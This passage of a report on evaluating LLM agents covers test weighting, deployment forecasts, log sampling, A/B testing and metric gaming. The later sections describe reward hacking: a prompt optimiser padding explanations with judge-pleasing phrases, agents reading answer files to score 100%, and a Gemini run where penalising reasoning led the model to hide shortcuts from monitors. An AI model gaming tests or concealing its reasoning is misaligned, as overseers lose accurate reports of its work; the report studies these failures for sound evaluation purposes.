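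The mix of requests can change too. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 98% of simple cases and 70% of complicated ones. If 80% of the test cases are simple, it scores 92.4% on the test. If only half of the live requests are simple, its success rate falls to 84%, although the agent hasn't changed. The shop can correct the test score by weighting each type of case by its share of live requests, as long as it has tested enough of each type.

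Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent built around an older one, and some teams keep the old model running alongside it. Retesting after every update is expensive, so She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, looked for a shorter test for an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Using records of 574 past test runs, they found that 200 well-chosen questions, or 38.5% of the full test, predicted the full score to within about one percentage point on average. They deployed a simpler method that uses a fixed set of questions at different levels of difficulty. A short test like this can reveal a decline quickly, but it can't be more realistic than the full test.

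After release, feedback may arrive late or from an unrepresentative group. One team told Pan and colleagues that its insurance agent's mistakes came to light only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' care. Ratings arrive sooner but can overrepresent unhappy customers. If 10% of customers are unhappy, and 30% of them leave a rating compared with 10% of the rest, a quarter of the ratings will come from unhappy customers.

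These problems can change which agent looks best, as well as how good each one looks. Patel argues in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) that rankings based on one overall score often don't carry over to new settings, and proposes judging a test by how well its ranking carries over. A shop could check its own test by ranking past versions of its agent by test score and by live results, then comparing the two rankings. It would need more than a few versions, because two unrelated rankings of four versions have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical.

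### A forecast compared with actual use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, the researchers took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model respond instead, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they made the forecast before they knew the outcome.

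In six of nine categories of disallowed content, the forecasts were closer to the real rates than the results from a set of deliberately difficult prompts. This is weak evidence that the forecasts are better, because if the two methods were equally good, the forecasts would still be closer in six or more categories about a quarter of the time. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a behaviour called "calculator hacking", which was 21 times as common in use as forecast.

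To find out why a forecast failed, the researchers also rerun the new model after release on conversations from its own live use. If the rate still differs from the one in production, the test environment is at fault, for example because its tools behave differently. If the rates match, the more likely cause is that users' requests have changed.

A shop could use the same method with last month's refund conversations, though it would have to restore each order to its state at the time. But a new service has no past conversations to replay, and the study measured how often models misbehaved, not how often they completed a task.

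### Measuring an agent after release

Most companies look first at the conversations that an automatic check or a complaint has flagged. These contain many failures, but they don't show how many went unflagged. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations in a month and flags 400, of which 120 contain a serious mistake. Reviewers also read 300 of the other 9,600 at random and find serious mistakes in six, or 2%. That suggests about 192 unflagged mistakes, so flagging caught only 120 of roughly 312. The sample is small, and the number of unflagged mistakes could be anywhere from about 70 to 410, but without it the shop wouldn't know there were any. Similarly, in the study by Pan and colleagues, the teams that use LLM judges have experts review the outputs the judge scores with low confidence, plus a random share of those it scores with high confidence.

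Many of the teams release in stages, starting with their own employees, because mistakes do less harm there and someone can correct them quickly. But employees know the company's products and procedures, so good results with them don't guarantee good results with customers. The next stage should be a small random share of customers rather than volunteers, who may be unusually patient or skilled.

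Random assignment also allows a fair comparison between versions. If the shop compares this month's agent with last month's, a holiday sale could explain the difference. In an A/B test, both versions run during the same sale. The shop should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, so that someone who returns with the same problem gets the same one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in resolution from 90% to 92%, it needs about 3,200 customers in each group. An A/B test is a poor way to study rare, serious failures, since it would need far more customers and expose them to the harm. Both versions should pass the hard gates before the test starts.

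After a serious mistake, reviewers can use the logs to reconstruct what the agent saw and did, identify the check that should have stopped it, and search for similar unreported cases. They should also confirm that the agent was wrong. In one of Wahi's tests, a contract that lacked required tax clauses was labelled acceptable because of a data-processing fault. The agent lost points for correctly flagging the omission, and the system tuning the agent then deleted the agent's tax rules to match the faulty label.

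Confirmed mistakes make good new test cases, preferably with the names changed and several variations added. The shop should report these cases separately because they aren't typical requests. It should also rerun the old version on them, because an agent that fails at random will pass many of the cases it failed before, and a new version can appear to fix problems that were partly bad luck. The standard for passing may also need to change. Several companies that worked with Lu, Xu and colleagues raised their requirements as agents improved. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable.

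### When the metric becomes the goal

A metric can be a good guide to quality until developers start using it to improve the agent. If they keep whichever prompt scores highest, they will sometimes keep one that raises the score without improving the agent's work. This problem is often called Goodhart's law.

Wahi describes an automatic system that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its scores from an LLM judge. The system added phrases that the judge scored highly to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23% to 80%, but the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts. In another test, agents scored 100% on 47 cases after finding files that contained the expected answers, compared with 68% without access to the files.

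The same thing can happen during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

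This run was small and wasn't part of any product, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google says this is why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. A shop can make a similar mistake without training a model if it chooses prompts by how rarely the agent admits an error. It may end up with an agent that makes just as many errors but admits fewer of them.

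Wahi proposes several remedies, each of which has limits:

| Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|
| Keep some test cases hidden from whoever is improving the agent | Most of Wahi's hidden sets had only four to eight cases |
| Let fixed rules reject a change even if the LLM judge approves it | The rules catch only the problems that someone anticipated |
| Add a case that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating | An agent that cheats selectively could fail this case on purpose |
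| Run the test again after each change, and undo the change if the score falls | The test may contain the same fault as the metric |

Retesting caught harmful changes in Wahi's system. The automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 of about 50 rounds of changes. The LLM judge had approved six of those 13, which then made the results worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 89% to 33%. The evidence from hidden cases is weaker. In the largest test, the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. The gain on hidden cases amounts to only two cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence of real improvement.

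Hidden cases also become less useful if developers use them too often. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 90%, on separate samples of 100 hidden cases. The highest-scoring version will typically score about 95% by luck. The team should test that version once more, on cases it didn't use to choose the version, and use the new score to decide whether to release it.
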